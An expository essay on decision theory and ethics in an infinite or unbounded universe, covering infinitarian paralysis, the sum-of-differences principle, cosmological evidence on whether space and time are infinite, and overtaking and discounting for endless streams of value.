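# Pursuing Goals in an Infinite or Unbounded Universe

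## What an infinite world is and where ordinary decision rules break

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it knows its goals but not what its act will lead to. The standard rule is to assign a number to every possible result, weight each number by its probability, and choose the act with the highest total. Many ethical theories also measure how good a world is by adding up the good and bad things in it. These methods work when there are finitely many things to add. But if the universe holds infinitely many people, the future has no end, or the possible prizes grow without limit, the total can be infinite for every act or fail to exist. Philosophers, economists and mathematicians have long worked on these problems but have not agreed on a replacement for the standard rule.

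A small finite case fixes the vocabulary. A doctor has three patients and two drugs. Drug A gives each patient 4 extra healthy years for certain. Drug B gives each patient 10 extra years with probability one half, and otherwise gives nobody anything. An *outcome* is one complete way the world could go, so drug B has two possible outcomes. The patients are the *locations of value*, the things in a world that carry value; in other problems the locations are moments or regions of space-time. *Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is, here the sum of the years gained: 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 for drug A, and 30 or 0 for drug B. A *prospect* is a probability distribution over outcomes. Its *expected utility* is the average of the utilities, weighted by probability:

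$$EU = \sum_{o} p(o)\,u(o)$$

For drug B this is ½ × 30 + ½ × 0 = 15. Since 15 is more than 12, the rule favours drug B.

The doctor has added twice, once over the patients within an outcome and once over the outcomes within a prospect. Either sum can have infinitely many terms. *Infinite Ethics* (Bostrom 2011) divides theories of this type into four parts: a rule for what has value, a rule for which part of the world to count, a rule for adding up, and a rule for choosing an act based on the totals. Proposed repairs can be classified by which part they change. Bostrom sees little hope in changing what has value, because any plausible candidate (pleasure, virtue, satisfied preferences) occurs infinitely often in an infinite world, so repairs have to change the other three parts.

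### Sums that tie and sums that depend on the order

Mathematicians define the sum of an endless list by its running totals. For ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ... these are ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on, which close in on 1, so the sum is 1. The running totals of 1 + 1 + 1 + ... and 2 + 2 + 2 + ... both pass every finite number, so by the usual convention both sums are +∞. A world where infinitely many people have two units of well-being each therefore ties in total well-being with a world where the same people have one unit each. Adding 5 to either sum also leaves it at +∞.

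Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, attributes the problem to the number system. The standard theory of summation has only one positive infinite value, so all infinitely valuable things count as equal. He instead uses the hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers to include many infinite sizes. With hyperreals, the second sum is exactly twice the first.

The total can also depend on the order in which people are counted, which is a worse problem than ties. Suppose that infinitely many happy people have a value of +1 each and infinitely many unhappy people have a value of −1 each. Counting them alternately gives a running total of 1, 0, 1, 0, .... Counting two happy people for every unhappy one gives 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, ..., which rises to +∞, and counting two unhappy people for every happy one makes the total fall to −∞. Each method counts every person exactly once, since neither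 group runs out. People have no built-in order (one could list them by age, height or distance from the Sun), so it is hard to see what would make one of these totals the right one.

Days come in an order, but adding values in that order does not guarantee a total. In Ord's example, 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ..., the running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and so on, with swings that keep growing.

Even a finite total can depend on the order in which the terms are added. The sum 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + ... is about 0.693, but if the same terms are rearranged so that two negative terms follow each positive one, the sum is about 0.347. In the nineteenth century Bernhard Riemann proved that reordering a sum like this one can make it equal any number. A finite total stays the same under every reordering exactly when the terms still have a finite sum without their minus signs. These terms do not, because 1 + ½ +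 ⅓ + ¼ + ... grows without limit.

### Four ways infinity enters a choice

One way a world can be infinite is by having infinitely many locations of value, such as people. This can happen if space goes on forever with people scattered throughout it, even if each life is finite in length and value. This kind of infinity arises when an agent must decide whether to save one life among infinitely many people, or when infinitely many copies of an agent all face the same decision.

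Endless time also provides infinitely many moments to count as locations, even if only one person ever exists. It adds an order of earlier and later, so one can at least ask which of two futures is ahead by a given date. The choice between two endless futures depends on this order, and so does the goal of reaching a good state and keeping it forever. Suffering that spreads forever through an infinite population combines endless time with infinitely many people, and how one judges it can depend on whether one counts by person or by moment. A tiny chance of an infinite reward usually involves endless time as well. In Pascal's wager, the best-known example, the reward is an eternity in heaven.

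Expected utility can also be infinite when every outcome is finite. In the St Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads, and wins 2ⁿ units of utility if that happens on toss *n*. The chance of stopping at toss *n* is 1 in 2ⁿ, so each possible stopping point adds exactly 1 to the expected utility, and the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + ... is infinite. A learning machine that considers every computable world runs a similar risk, since it averages over infinitely many hypotheses about which world it is in.

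The remaining way ordinary decision rules break involves no infinite sum. Suppose someone can name any whole number *n* and is guaranteed *n* good days. Every option has a known, finite value, but for every option there is a better one, so no one can follow a rule that says to choose the best. Capping utility does not help, because if the reward is 1 − 1/*n*, no option is worth more than 1 and there is still no best one. The same problem arises when waiting always leads to a better reward, except that the options are spread over time as a series of choices. A finer theory of infinite sums might help with populations, futures and gambles, but it would not help here, because the options' values are already known and ranked.

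### Comparing without totals

When totals fail, one can still compare two options piece by piece. A few principles for doing so recur throughout the subject.

Under the *Pareto principle*, one outcome is better than another if every location does at least as well in it and some do better. Bostrom illustrates this with an immortal whose days are worth 2, 2, 2, ... in one world and 1, 1, 1, ... in another. The totals tie, but every day is better in the first world. The principle is solid but applies to a narrow range of cases. If the second world is changed to 1, 3, 1, 1, 1, ..., the principle no longer applies because the second day is now better there, although hardly anyone would hesitate to pick the first life.

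*Anonymity* is the requirement that it should not matter who gets what. Its finite form allows finitely many swaps. If Ann has 5 and Ben has 1, the outcome is exactly as good as one where Ann has 1 and Ben has 5 and everyone else stays the same. Its unrestricted form allows the values of infinitely many locations to be reassigned at once, which conflicts with Pareto. Suppose people are numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on. In world A, the even-numbered people have 1 and the odd-numbered people have 0. World B is the same except that persons 1, 5, 9, 13, ... also have 1. By Pareto, B is better. But both worlds contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so a one-to-one reassignment turns A into B, and by unrestricted anonymity they are equally good. We therefore have to give up either Pareto or unrestricted anonymity, though finite anonymity is compatible with Pareto.

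*Statewise dominance* is the corresponding principle for uncertainty: a prospect is better if it gives a better outcome in every state of the world. If one bet pays 3 on heads and 6 on tails, and another pays 2 on heads and 5 on tails, the first is better whatever the odds of the coin. Two St Petersburg gambles could be played on the same coin tosses, one with the normal prizes and the other with every prize doubled. The doubled version pays more however the coin lands, but both have an expected utility of +∞, so comparing expected utilities doesn't rank it higher. Ord considers such violations of dominance one of the serious problems with the standard treatment.

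### Is the actual universe infinite?

Bostrom calls a world *canonically infinite* if, for some fixed positive amount ε, it contains infinitely many local things (lives, experiences, societies) with a value of at least ε and infinitely many with a value of −ε or lower. The amount must be fixed because infinitely many goods can have a finite sum if their values shrink fast enough. He argues that if space is infinite in the way cosmologists have in mind, it contains infinitely many planets and so, with probability one, infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones. In 2011 he took the evidence to suggest that the world is probably infinite. The measurements of 2026 leave the question open.

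Positively curved space closes up on itself, as the surface of a ball does, and is finite. Flat or negatively curved space can be infinite. Cosmologists report curvature as a number, Ω_K, whose sign is opposite to that of the curvature: zero means flat, a positive value means negatively curved or "open", and a negative value means positively curved or "closed". In *DESI DR2 Results IV*, Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) combined distances from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which maps galaxies and quasars, with data on the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe. They obtained Ω_K = 0.0021 ± 0.0011, which is about two standard deviations on the open side of flat, and they regard it as consistent with flatness.

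I would not build anything on the lean towards open space, to judge by the other analyses.

 

Giarè, Lee and Di Valentino (2026), in *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies*, found a similar value, 0.0024 ± 0.0011, assuming that dark energy (whatever drives the accelerating expansion) has constant density. When they let dark energy change over time, the value fell to about 0.001 ± 0.0013, which is no evidence of curvature. Turner, Dhawan and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe*, left out the microwave background and got values between 0.22 and 0.33 from three collections of supernovae, but their error bars were roughly a hundred times wider than those of Adame and colleagues. The preference for open space weakened when they removed the nearer supernovae, and in one collection the central value turned negative.

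Even a perfect measurement of curvature would not settle whether space is infinite. In *The Topology of the Universe*, Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues (2026) call it a long-standing misconception that flat or negatively curved space must be infinite. Space can be flat everywhere and still wrap around, like a video-game screen where whatever leaves on the right comes back on the left. Ten of the eighteen types of flat space have finite volume.

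If space wrapped around on a small enough scale, the microwave background would show matching circles in different parts of the sky. Searches have found none. According to Mihaylov, Martin Barandiaran and colleagues (2026), in *Cosmic topology. Part Va. Information content of the observable Universe*, this means that any straight path that leaves our position and returns to it must be longer than about 98.5 per cent of the diameter of the region visible in the microwave background, which is about 28 billion parsecs, or 91 billion light-years. For two sample shapes, they calculate that an ideal three-dimensional survey could detect wrapping on scales up to 25 per cent larger than the microwave background alone allows. A finite space too large for either method would look the same as an infinite one. As *The Status of Cosmic Topology after Planck Data* (2016) points out, observers could discover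 that space is finite if it is small enough, but no measurement can prove that it is infinite.

Whether time is endless is just as uncertain. If dark energy is a cosmological constant, the universe will expand forever. But Adame and colleagues find that changing dark energy fits the data better than a constant does, at 2.7 standard deviations, or 3.2 with supernovae included, so any forecast of the far future depends on a model that current data cast some doubt on. Even endless expansion would not guarantee endless life, since physical limits may stop anything of value from lasting forever.

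None of this uncertainty gets the standard rule out of trouble. Suppose that an agent gives probability *p* to a world of infinite positive value, and that otherwise its act would produce a finite value *v*. The expected value is

$$p \cdot (+\infty) + (1-p)\cdot v = +\infty$$

for every *p* above zero, one in a billion as much as one half, and whatever *v* is. In a canonically infinite world the negative value is infinite too, and then the net total does not exist. The agent could escape by setting *p* to exactly zero, but under the usual rule for learning from evidence a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the telescopes find. That is a strange attitude to take to a hypothesis that working cosmologists treat as live.

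Bostrom notes that someone offered Pascal's wager can reply that she does not want heaven infinitely much, since the theory of rational choice does not require her to. This reply is not available to someone who holds that the value of a world is the sum of the values of its parts, because infinitely many parts above some fixed positive value add up to an infinite amount. Under the standard decision rule, that view implies that no act is better than any other, which Bostrom calls infinitarian paralysis.

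## Saving one life when infinitely many people exist

A lifeguard can save a swimmer who will otherwise drown, and if she does, he will go on to live a good life. Suppose she believes that the universe is canonically infinite, with infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones, and she judges an act by how good it makes the world as a whole. If Bostrom's argument for infinitarian paralysis is sound, she has no reason to save him.

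### The argument for paralysis

The argument runs as follows.

1. The universe is canonically infinite.
2. The value of a world is the sum of the values of its parts, so this universe contains an infinite amount of good and an infinite amount of bad.
3. A human act can add or remove only a finite amount of either.
4. Adding a finite amount to an infinite one, or subtracting it, leaves the infinite amount unchanged.
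5. Every act therefore leaves the same amounts of good and bad in the world. If the rightness of an act depends on those amounts, no act is better than any other.

Step 4 is a rule of cardinal arithmetic, in which two collections are the same size if their members can be paired one to one. Suppose the swimmer drowns, and the happy people in the universe hold tickets numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If he survives instead, he can take ticket 1 while everyone else moves up by one. Everyone then has a ticket from the same set, so there are exactly as many happy people as if he had drowned.

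A very large but finite universe would not cause this problem. Bostrom imagines that a hundred thousand other planets each had a holocaust of their own. The one on Earth would then be a tiny share of all suffering, but it would still have added millions of destroyed lives to the total. An act in a finite universe can matter because of the absolute difference it makes, however small a fraction of the total that is, but by step 4 an act in an infinite universe makes no absolute difference either.

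The conclusion applies to large acts as well as small ones. It means that causing another holocaust would be morally no different from preventing one, and Bostrom takes this to refute any theory that implies it. Some philosophers reject a theory if it goes badly wrong in any possible case, while others require only that it give sensible advice in cases people are likely to face. The standard theory fails even this weaker requirement, because an agent who assigns any nonzero probability to an infinite universe gets the same expected totals for every act.

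The argument applies most obviously to classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total of pleasure minus pain, but it also applies to theories that do not rank worlds by their total well-being. Average utilitarians care about well-being per person. If an act makes one of *N* people better off by 1 unit, the average rises by 1/*N*, which shrinks towards zero as *N* grows without limit. Prioritarians give extra weight to gains for people who are badly off. They might give extra weight to saving the swimmer's life, but a finite gain multiplied by a finite weight is still finite.

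Many people hold a mixed view that we should promote well-being but also keep our promises and not kill anyone. On such a view, the lifeguard may still have a duty to swim because it is her job, but the part about promoting well-being gives her no reason to. The argument does not apply to a theory that does not add up value across the world, or that does not judge acts by whether they increase that value.

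### Four rules and what to change

The four parts into which Bostrom divides a theory each have a standard setting, and the standard settings together produce paralysis.

| Rule | Standard setting | Replacements that Bostrom considers |
|---|---|---|
| Value: what is good or bad, and by how much | Pleasure, satisfied preferences, virtue and so on | None, since all of these occur infinitely often |
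| Domain: which part of the world counts | The whole universe | Only what the act causes; or everything, with less weight for what is far away |
| Aggregation: how to combine the values | The cardinal sum | Comparison location by location; value per unit of space-time; hyperreal totals |
| Selection: how to choose an act | Highest expected value | Ignoring infinite worlds; giving infinite stakes priority; judging what all of one's copies do together |

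He wants a repair that ends the paralysis without requiring people to sacrifice everything for a tiny chance at an infinite good. It should also keep the original reasons for adding up value and not distort ordinary decisions.

Giving less weight to distant things does badly on these tests. Infinitely many people may be alive at once, so discounting by time alone would not be enough. The agent would also have to care less about people the further away they live. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that nobody would defend caring some percentage less per yard. Even with such a discount, the total can be infinite. If the weight halves with each step outward but the value at each step triples, the weighted values are 1.5, 2.25, 3.375 and so on, and their sum is infinite. To guarantee a finite total in every case, the agent would have to give no weight to anything beyond some distance.

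### Adding up differences

The lifeguard's two possible worlds are the same nearly everywhere. If she totals the value of each world before comparing them, the infinitely many lives that are equally good either way obscure the value of saving the swimmer. She can avoid this by subtracting first and then adding up the differences. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023) call this principle the *sum of differences* in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*. Their working paper is now a chapter in Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a collection on the view that the value of present acts depends mainly on their effects on the far future.

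Let V₁(*l*) and V₂(*l*) be the values at location *l* in two outcomes. The principle compares the outcomes by

$$\sum_{l}\bigl(V_1(l)-V_2(l)\bigr)$$

The first outcome is better if this sum is positive, including +∞, and the two are equally good if it is zero. If the sum depends on the order in which the locations are added, the principle does not rank the outcomes. A location that does not exist in an outcome counts as 0 in that outcome.

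Suppose one outcome has the values 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, ... and another has 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, ..., with every later value equal to 1. Both totals are infinite, but the differences, first minus second, are −1, 1, 1, 0, 0, ..., which add up to 1, so the first outcome is better. Adding up only the three locations where the outcomes differ gives the same answer, 2 against 1. If the swimmer's whole life is worth 70 when the lifeguard saves him and 30 when she does not, and nobody else is affected, the differences add up to 40 in favor of saving him.

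Almost every proposal for extending additive theories to infinite worlds implies this principle. The few exceptions that Tarsney and Wilkinson know of violate Pareto. The principle includes Pareto, so anyone who adopts it has to give up unrestricted anonymity.

Bostrom objects that methods of this family only rank worlds, while agents who are unsure what their acts will do also need to know how much better one world is than another. Suppose the lifeguard can either save one person for certain or try a manoeuvre that saves three people with probability *p* and otherwise nobody. Ranking three saved above one saved above none does not determine how high *p* has to be for the manoeuvre to be better. Where the sum of differences is finite, however, it also measures how much better one outcome is than another. If the lives are equally valuable, the manoeuvre is better when *p* is above one third.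 But to reach that answer, she also needs a rule for comparing prospects, which the sum of differences does not supply.

### Adding up differences in probability

Tarsney and Wilkinson supply one, the *sum of value-probability differences*. For every location and every value that it might have, take the probability of that value under one prospect and subtract its probability under the other. Multiply the result by the value, and add everything up:

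$$\sum_{(v,l)} v\,\bigl[P_1(V(l)=v)-P_2(V(l)=v)\bigr]$$

The first prospect is better if the sum is positive whatever the order of the terms. One example has two prospects, each with two equally likely outcomes.

| Prospect | Probability | Location 1 | Location 2 | Location 3 | Each later location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| P₁ | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P₂ | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
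| P₂ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At location 1, P₁ yields a 2 for certain and P₂ yields it half the time, so the term is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. Location 2 contributes 2 × (0.5 − 0) = 1, and location 3 contributes 2 × (0 − 0.5) = −1. From location 4 onward, both prospects yield a 1 half the time, so each of these infinitely many locations contributes 1 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. The sum is 1, so P₁ is better. P₁ also has the higher expected subtotal over the first three locations, 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 compared with 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 for P₂.

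The later locations don't affect the comparison between P₁ and P₂, even if the choice affects the people there. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether everyone from location 4 onward gets 1 or 0. If the agent chooses P₁, they get 1 on heads, and if she chooses P₂, they get 1 on tails. Her choice then changes what infinitely many people receive, however the coin lands. But each of them has the same chances either way, and the principle uses only those chances.

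No one can strengthen this principle in every attractive way at once. Tarsney and Wilkinson describe a conflict between statewise dominance and the idea that a prospect is better if it raises the expected value at every location. Suppose a lottery picks the number *n* with probability 1 in 2ⁿ, takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ units from person *n*, and gives 1 unit to everyone else. Whatever number comes up, one person has a finite loss and infinitely many people gain. By the sum of differences, every possible outcome is then better than having no lottery, so statewise dominance favors the lottery. But everyone can expect to lose more than 1 unit, so the other principle favors having no lottery. Person 1, for example, can expect ½ × 1 − ½ × 4 = −1.5, and person 2 can expect ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 8 = −1.25. The sum of value-probability differences does not rank the two options, because its positive and negative terms each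 have an infinite total. It therefore leaves agents free to follow either principle.

### What an agent can ignore

The very distant future is much like the coin toss. According to current physics, stars will burn out and the universe will approach heat death, a state with no usable energy to support life. But some versions of the standard cosmological model allow random fluctuations to continue forever, and occasionally a fluctuation would assemble a working brain. Physicists call these *Boltzmann brains*, and there would be infinitely many of them. Tarsney and Wilkinson consider this the most credible way for our causal future to contain infinite value.

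The lifeguard's choice might slightly change gravity or electric fields, and so alter which Boltzmann brains form and what they experience. But she has no evidence that a brain at any particular place and time is more likely if she swims than if she stays in her chair. Each of these locations therefore contributes zero to the comparison, so she can weigh her options as if the brains did not exist.

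The sum of differences handles this case better than restricting the domain to the changes an agent causes. Bostrom considers an endless line of people with values 1, −1, 1, −1, ..., in which an agent can raise one person from 1 to 2. The world's total value is undefined whether or not she does it. If she counts only the changes she causes, the result is +1, so she ought to help even though helping does not make the world better. Bostrom considers this a drawback, since the theory was supposed to be about making the world better. The sum of differences also tells her to help, but because the world in which she helps is better.

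The two approaches also treat unpredictable effects differently. If the lifeguard's choice alters infinitely many Boltzmann brains, the causal approach has to count all of those changes, and the total may be undefined. The changes cancel in the sum of value-probability differences, because she cannot predict which way they will go.

Bostrom also considers limiting the domain to the agent's future light cone, the region that a light signal from her could reach. He objects that if faster-than-light influence turned out to be possible, the people it harmed would matter as much as anyone else. Even if nothing travels faster than light, an act could affect infinitely many people in a spatially infinite universe that goes through endless cycles.

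*Eternal Futures and Finite Agency*, a forum essay responding to the published chapter, raises a different objection to the idea of "affectable" parts of the universe. It argues that this idea does not fit with eternalism, the view that past, present and future are equally real, because it is hard to see how anyone could affect a future that already exists. This objection to the principle is weak because the principle uses only the probabilities given each option. An eternalist can think that tomorrow is as real as today and still believe that the swimmer is more likely to be alive tomorrow if the lifeguard swims.

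Average utilitarians have more trouble ignoring the people they cannot affect. In an example adapted from *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020), ten billion people have a well-being of 1. One option raises them all to 2, and the other adds 40 billion new people at 1.5. The first option has the higher average, 2 compared with 1.4. But if there are also 100 billion people elsewhere with a well-being of 1 whom neither option affects, the averages become about 1.09 and 1.13, so the second option is better by the average utilitarian's standard.

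Tarsney and Thomas prove that as the unaffected population grows, average utilitarianism comes to agree with an additive theory that sums how far each person is above or below the unaffected population's average well-being. In the example that average is 1, so the first option is worth 10 billion × 1 and the second is worth 40 billion × 0.5, or twice as much. They suggest using such results to extend average views to infinite populations. An averagist who did so could compare differences like everybody else, but would still need to estimate how well off the rest of the universe is.

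### When infinitely many people are within reach

So far, the agent has changed the prospects of only finitely many people, but some speculative hypotheses would allow her to change the prospects of infinitely many. In the physicist Lee Smolin's model of cosmological natural selection, universes give rise to new universes, and our descendants might learn to create them deliberately. Other physicists have explored whether a computer could complete infinitely many steps in a finite time, which might allow it to simulate infinitely many minds. If either is possible, raising the chance that humanity survives this century also raises the chance that infinitely many people will exist. The agent's choice would also bear on infinitely many people if it were evidence of what her copies elsewhere do.

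Some of these cases are easy to judge, such as one from Tarsney and Wilkinson in which an infinite population will come into existence with probability 0.50, and everyone in it will have a life worth 1. An act raises the probability to 0.51. Each possible person contributes 1 × (0.51 − 0.50) = 0.01, and infinitely many contributions of 0.01 add up to +∞ in any order. The act is therefore better, and no finite loss could outweigh it, which is a separate problem when the probabilities are tiny.

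The next case needs a small addition to the principle. An infinite population exists with probability 0.1 whatever the agent does. Without the agent's act, there is a 0.05 probability that its members all have lives worth 2 and a 0.05 probability that they all have lives worth 1. The act changes these probabilities to 0.051 and 0.049, which is clearly an improvement. But each location contributes 2 × 0.001 = 0.002 for the higher value and 1 × (−0.001) = −0.001 for the lower one, so the sum has infinitely many positive and infinitely many negative terms, and its total depends on their order. Tarsney and Wilkinson therefore allow the agent to measure values from a baseline. If the baseline is 1 at each location, the terms become (2 − 1) × 0.001 = 0.001 and (1 − 1) × (−0.001) = 0, and the sum is +∞.

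The hard case is the same as the easy case, except that the future people have the values 1, −1, 1, −1, .... Raising their chance of existing from 0.50 to 0.51 now contributes 0.01, −0.01, 0.01, −0.01, .... In this order, the running total alternates between 0.01 and 0, but counting the people in a different order can make it grow or fall without limit, and measuring from a baseline does not solve this problem.

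When infinitely many people are happy and infinitely many are unhappy, the ratio of happy to unhappy people is defined only if something puts the people in order. Without an order, we can't say that the good and bad lives balance and conclude that saving one life is neutral. People's positions in space and time might provide an order, and some theories use them to rank cases like this one. An agent who adopts such a theory accepts that where people are can affect how good the world is, even if their lives are the same.

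A choice between societies raises a similar difficulty. Suppose an infinite future population will have the values 2, 6, 2, 6, ... or 3, 4, 3, 4, ..., depending on which norms take hold. The first pattern has the higher average, but infinitely many people do better under the second. An act that makes the first pattern slightly more likely is better for one infinite group and worse for another, so the principle does not rank it.

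Whether an act benefits infinitely many locations and harms infinitely many others can depend on what counts as the same location across outcomes. Tarsney and Wilkinson give the example of an act that changes how a future society treats humans and other animals. If every location is either human in all outcomes or animal in all outcomes, the act may do both. If locations are positions in space-time, each position might hold a human or an animal. The act could then change the prospects of all positions in much the same way, and there might be no conflict to resolve.

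Many choices, such as what to eat for breakfast, plausibly make no difference to whether humanity survives, and the principle handles them well. It is most likely to fail for choices with large long-term effects, which are the ones longtermists care about most. If such choices were incomparable on a large scale, Tarsney and Wilkinson think that many people would sensibly give up the additive theory. They still find it more plausible than the alternatives and hope for an extension that leaves few real choices unranked, though no one has found one yet.

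### Is our reach finite?

The hard cases would not matter in practice if nobody could ever affect infinitely many people. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue that known physics guarantees this. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so most distant galaxies are receding too fast for anything from Earth to reach them. The present distance of the furthest place that a light signal sent now could ever reach is

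$$\chi = c\int_{\text{now}}^{\infty}\frac{dt}{a(t)}$$

where *c* is the speed of light and *a*(*t*) is the size of the universe at time *t* relative to its size today. If *a*(*t*) grows fast enough, the integral is finite. Sandberg and Manheim give a distance of 14.5 billion light-years, compared with 46.5 billion to the edge of the observable universe.

Time is also limited, they argue, because ordinary matter eventually decays, black holes evaporate, and only isolated particles remain, drifting apart. Finally, a finite region can store only a finite amount of information, at most about 8 × 10¹²¹ bits for the reachable universe. So there are only finitely many ways to arrange what we can reach, and it can contain only finitely many people and goods.

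Someone might still insist that a human life is infinitely more valuable than a banana. Sandberg and Manheim answer that in a finite universe a large enough finite value is enough. If at most *M* bananas can exist, valuing each banana at 1 and each life at *M* + 1 ensures that no possible number of bananas outweighs a life. This works when outcomes are certain, but it makes a sufficiently small chance of saving a life worth less than one banana, which someone who held the original view would reject.

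They reply that some probabilities are too small to matter. In their view, an agent making a decision should ignore any probability so low that no evidence the universe could contain would convince her that the event had happened.

Parts of the physics could turn out to be wrong. When Sandberg and Manheim wrote, they saw no evidence for or against dark energy that changes over time, but later measurements from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument give some evidence for it. Such a change would not necessarily remove the limit on our reach, which depends on the ratio of pressure to energy density in whatever dominates the universe. This ratio is −1 for a cosmological constant, and the limit remains as long as the ratio stays below −1/3. Sandberg and Manheim add that past advances in physics have mostly tightened the limits on what is possible, and that several independent pieces of physics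 would all have to be wrong for settlement to continue forever.

These are good reasons to think our acts are unlikely to have infinite effects, but they do not reduce the probability to zero. Sandberg and Manheim concede that if there is any chance they are wrong, the expected value is infinite again. A commenter in a forum discussion, *The Upper Limit of Value*, estimates that there is more than a one in a thousand chance that we misunderstand physics in a way that allows infinities. That is much too high to dismiss, and vastly higher than the probabilities that Sandberg and Manheim's argument about evidence would exclude. Bostrom had already raised the same objection to the causal approach.

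The effect of the remaining probability depends on the agent's decision rule. If she maximises the expected total, any probability above zero is enough for paralysis. If she uses the sum of value-probability differences, the mere possibility of infinite effects does not stop her from comparing her options. The comparison fails only if her choice changes the probabilities at infinitely many locations and the resulting sum depends on the order of its terms. The finite-reach argument makes it less likely that she can affect so many locations, but it cannot show that her options give exactly the same probabilities at all but finitely many locations.

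She could leave every infinite world out of her calculations. Bostrom tests this policy with a realistic case in which a research council has to choose between two groups of physicists. The Oxford group wants to study a theory on which the universe is canonically infinite, and the Cambridge group wants to study one on which it is finite. Funding a true theory does more good than funding a false one, and the Oxford proposal is slightly stronger on ordinary grounds. But a council that ignores infinite worlds ignores the worlds in which the Oxford theory is true, so it funds the weaker Cambridge proposal.

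Another response is to accept that infinite effects count and ask which acts they favour. Bostrom supposes that the most likely way to produce infinite value is for our descendants to discover physics that lets them create infinitely many people. Ending world hunger seems more likely than genocide to lead to a civilisation that survives long enough to do this and uses the power well. Similarly, the lifeguard could reason that saving the swimmer, if it affects that distant possibility at all, is more likely to help than to harm. But this works only if she can say which infinite futures are good. If the people our descendants create have the values 1, −1, 1, −1, ..., she cannot use the sum of value-probability differences to determine whether making them more likely is an improvement.

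## Choosing between two endless futures

In an example from Bostrom, an immortal can start one of two lives. In the steady life, her days are worth 3, 2, 3, 2, and so on, in units of well-being. In the uneven life, they are worth 4, 0, 4, 0, and so on. The choice affects nobody else, and she knows exactly what each life will bring. Bostrom finds it plausible that she ought to choose the steady life.

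Summing the differences between the two lives gives her no reason to choose the steady one. The steady life is 1 unit worse on every odd day and 2 units better on every even day, so the differences are −1, 2, −1, 2, ..., and their total depends on the order in which she adds them. But the days of a life, unlike people scattered through an infinite universe, come in an order, and several methods use that order.

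### Running totals and averages

She could keep a running total for each life.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady life | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| Uneven life | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Lead of the steady life | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

From day 4 on, the steady life is always ahead. *Overtaking* ranks one stream of value above another when this happens, that is, when there is a time *T* after which its running total stays higher:

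$$(x_1-y_1)+(x_2-y_2)+\dots+(x_t-y_t)>0\quad\text{for every day } t \text{ after } T$$

*Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame, 2007) uses a slightly stricter version, in which the lead must also stay above some fixed positive amount. The steady life passes that test too, because its lead never drops below 1 after day 3.

The verdict depends on counting the days in their natural order. If she counted three odd days for every even one (days 1, 3, 5, 2, then 7, 9, 11, 4 and so on), the steady life's lead would run −1, −2, −3, −1, −2, −3, −4, −2, ..., and the uneven life would stay ahead forever. Nobody lives her days in that order, so this is a weak objection to using overtaking for a single life, but it is a much stronger one if the numbers belong to separate people.

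Overtaking also needs a first day from which to add up well-being. Bostrom considers an immortal who has always existed and whose days have always followed one of the two patterns. By any date she has already had infinite well-being on either pattern, so there are no running totals to compare. She can still compare the averages, which are 2.5 a day for the steady pattern and 2 for the uneven one. Any stretch of at least four consecutive days also contains more well-being on the steady pattern.

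The long-run average gives the right answer here, but no finite change affects it. Suppose the steady life came with an extra million units on day 1. After *n* days they would add 1,000,000/*n* to the average, which shrinks to zero as *n* grows, so the long-run average would still be 2.5. Ranking the two versions equally violates Pareto, because one day is better and no day is worse. Ord compares ordinary infinite totals to an overexposed photograph and averaging to a dark filter over the lens, which brings out the difference between 2.5 and 2 but hides smaller ones.

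### Counting later days for less

With *pure time preference*, later value gets less weight merely because it is later. The usual form multiplies the value of each day by a discount factor *d*, between 0 and 1, once for every day of waiting:

$$V = x_1 + d\,x_2 + d^2x_3 + d^3x_4 + \dots$$

The steady life is then worth (3 + 2*d*)/(1 − *d*²) and the uneven life 4/(1 − *d*²). The steady life is better only if 3 + 2*d* is more than 4, which means *d* is more than 0.5. With *d* = 0.9, the totals are about 25.3 and 21.1. With *d* = 0.4, they are about 4.5 and 4.8, and the uneven life is better because its good day comes first.

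An agent who dislikes favouring early days could use the *patient limit*, a rule Zame describes. It ranks one stream above another if the first has a higher discounted total for every discount factor *d* close enough to 1. The steady life is better by this rule too.

Discounting is attractive because it nearly always gives an answer. If no day can be worth more than *M*, no life can be worth more than *M*/(1 − *d*), so every total is finite and any two lives can be compared. According to HET Website's *Intertemporal Social Welfare Functions*, this is why the economist Tjalling Koopmans proposed discounting in 1965. Economists wanted to find the best path for a whole economy, and comparing running totals left too many paths unranked. They could use a formula that Paul Samuelson had put forward in 1937. Mathematicians who study learning agents also use discount factors to keep totals finite.

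Koopmans also derived discounting from a set of axioms. Tungodden, in *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions*, calls these axioms seemingly compelling but finds that the resulting rule has outcomes that are hard to justify. One such outcome could be that, at a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, one death today counts as much as about 145 deaths in 500 years, or about 21,000 in 1,000 years.

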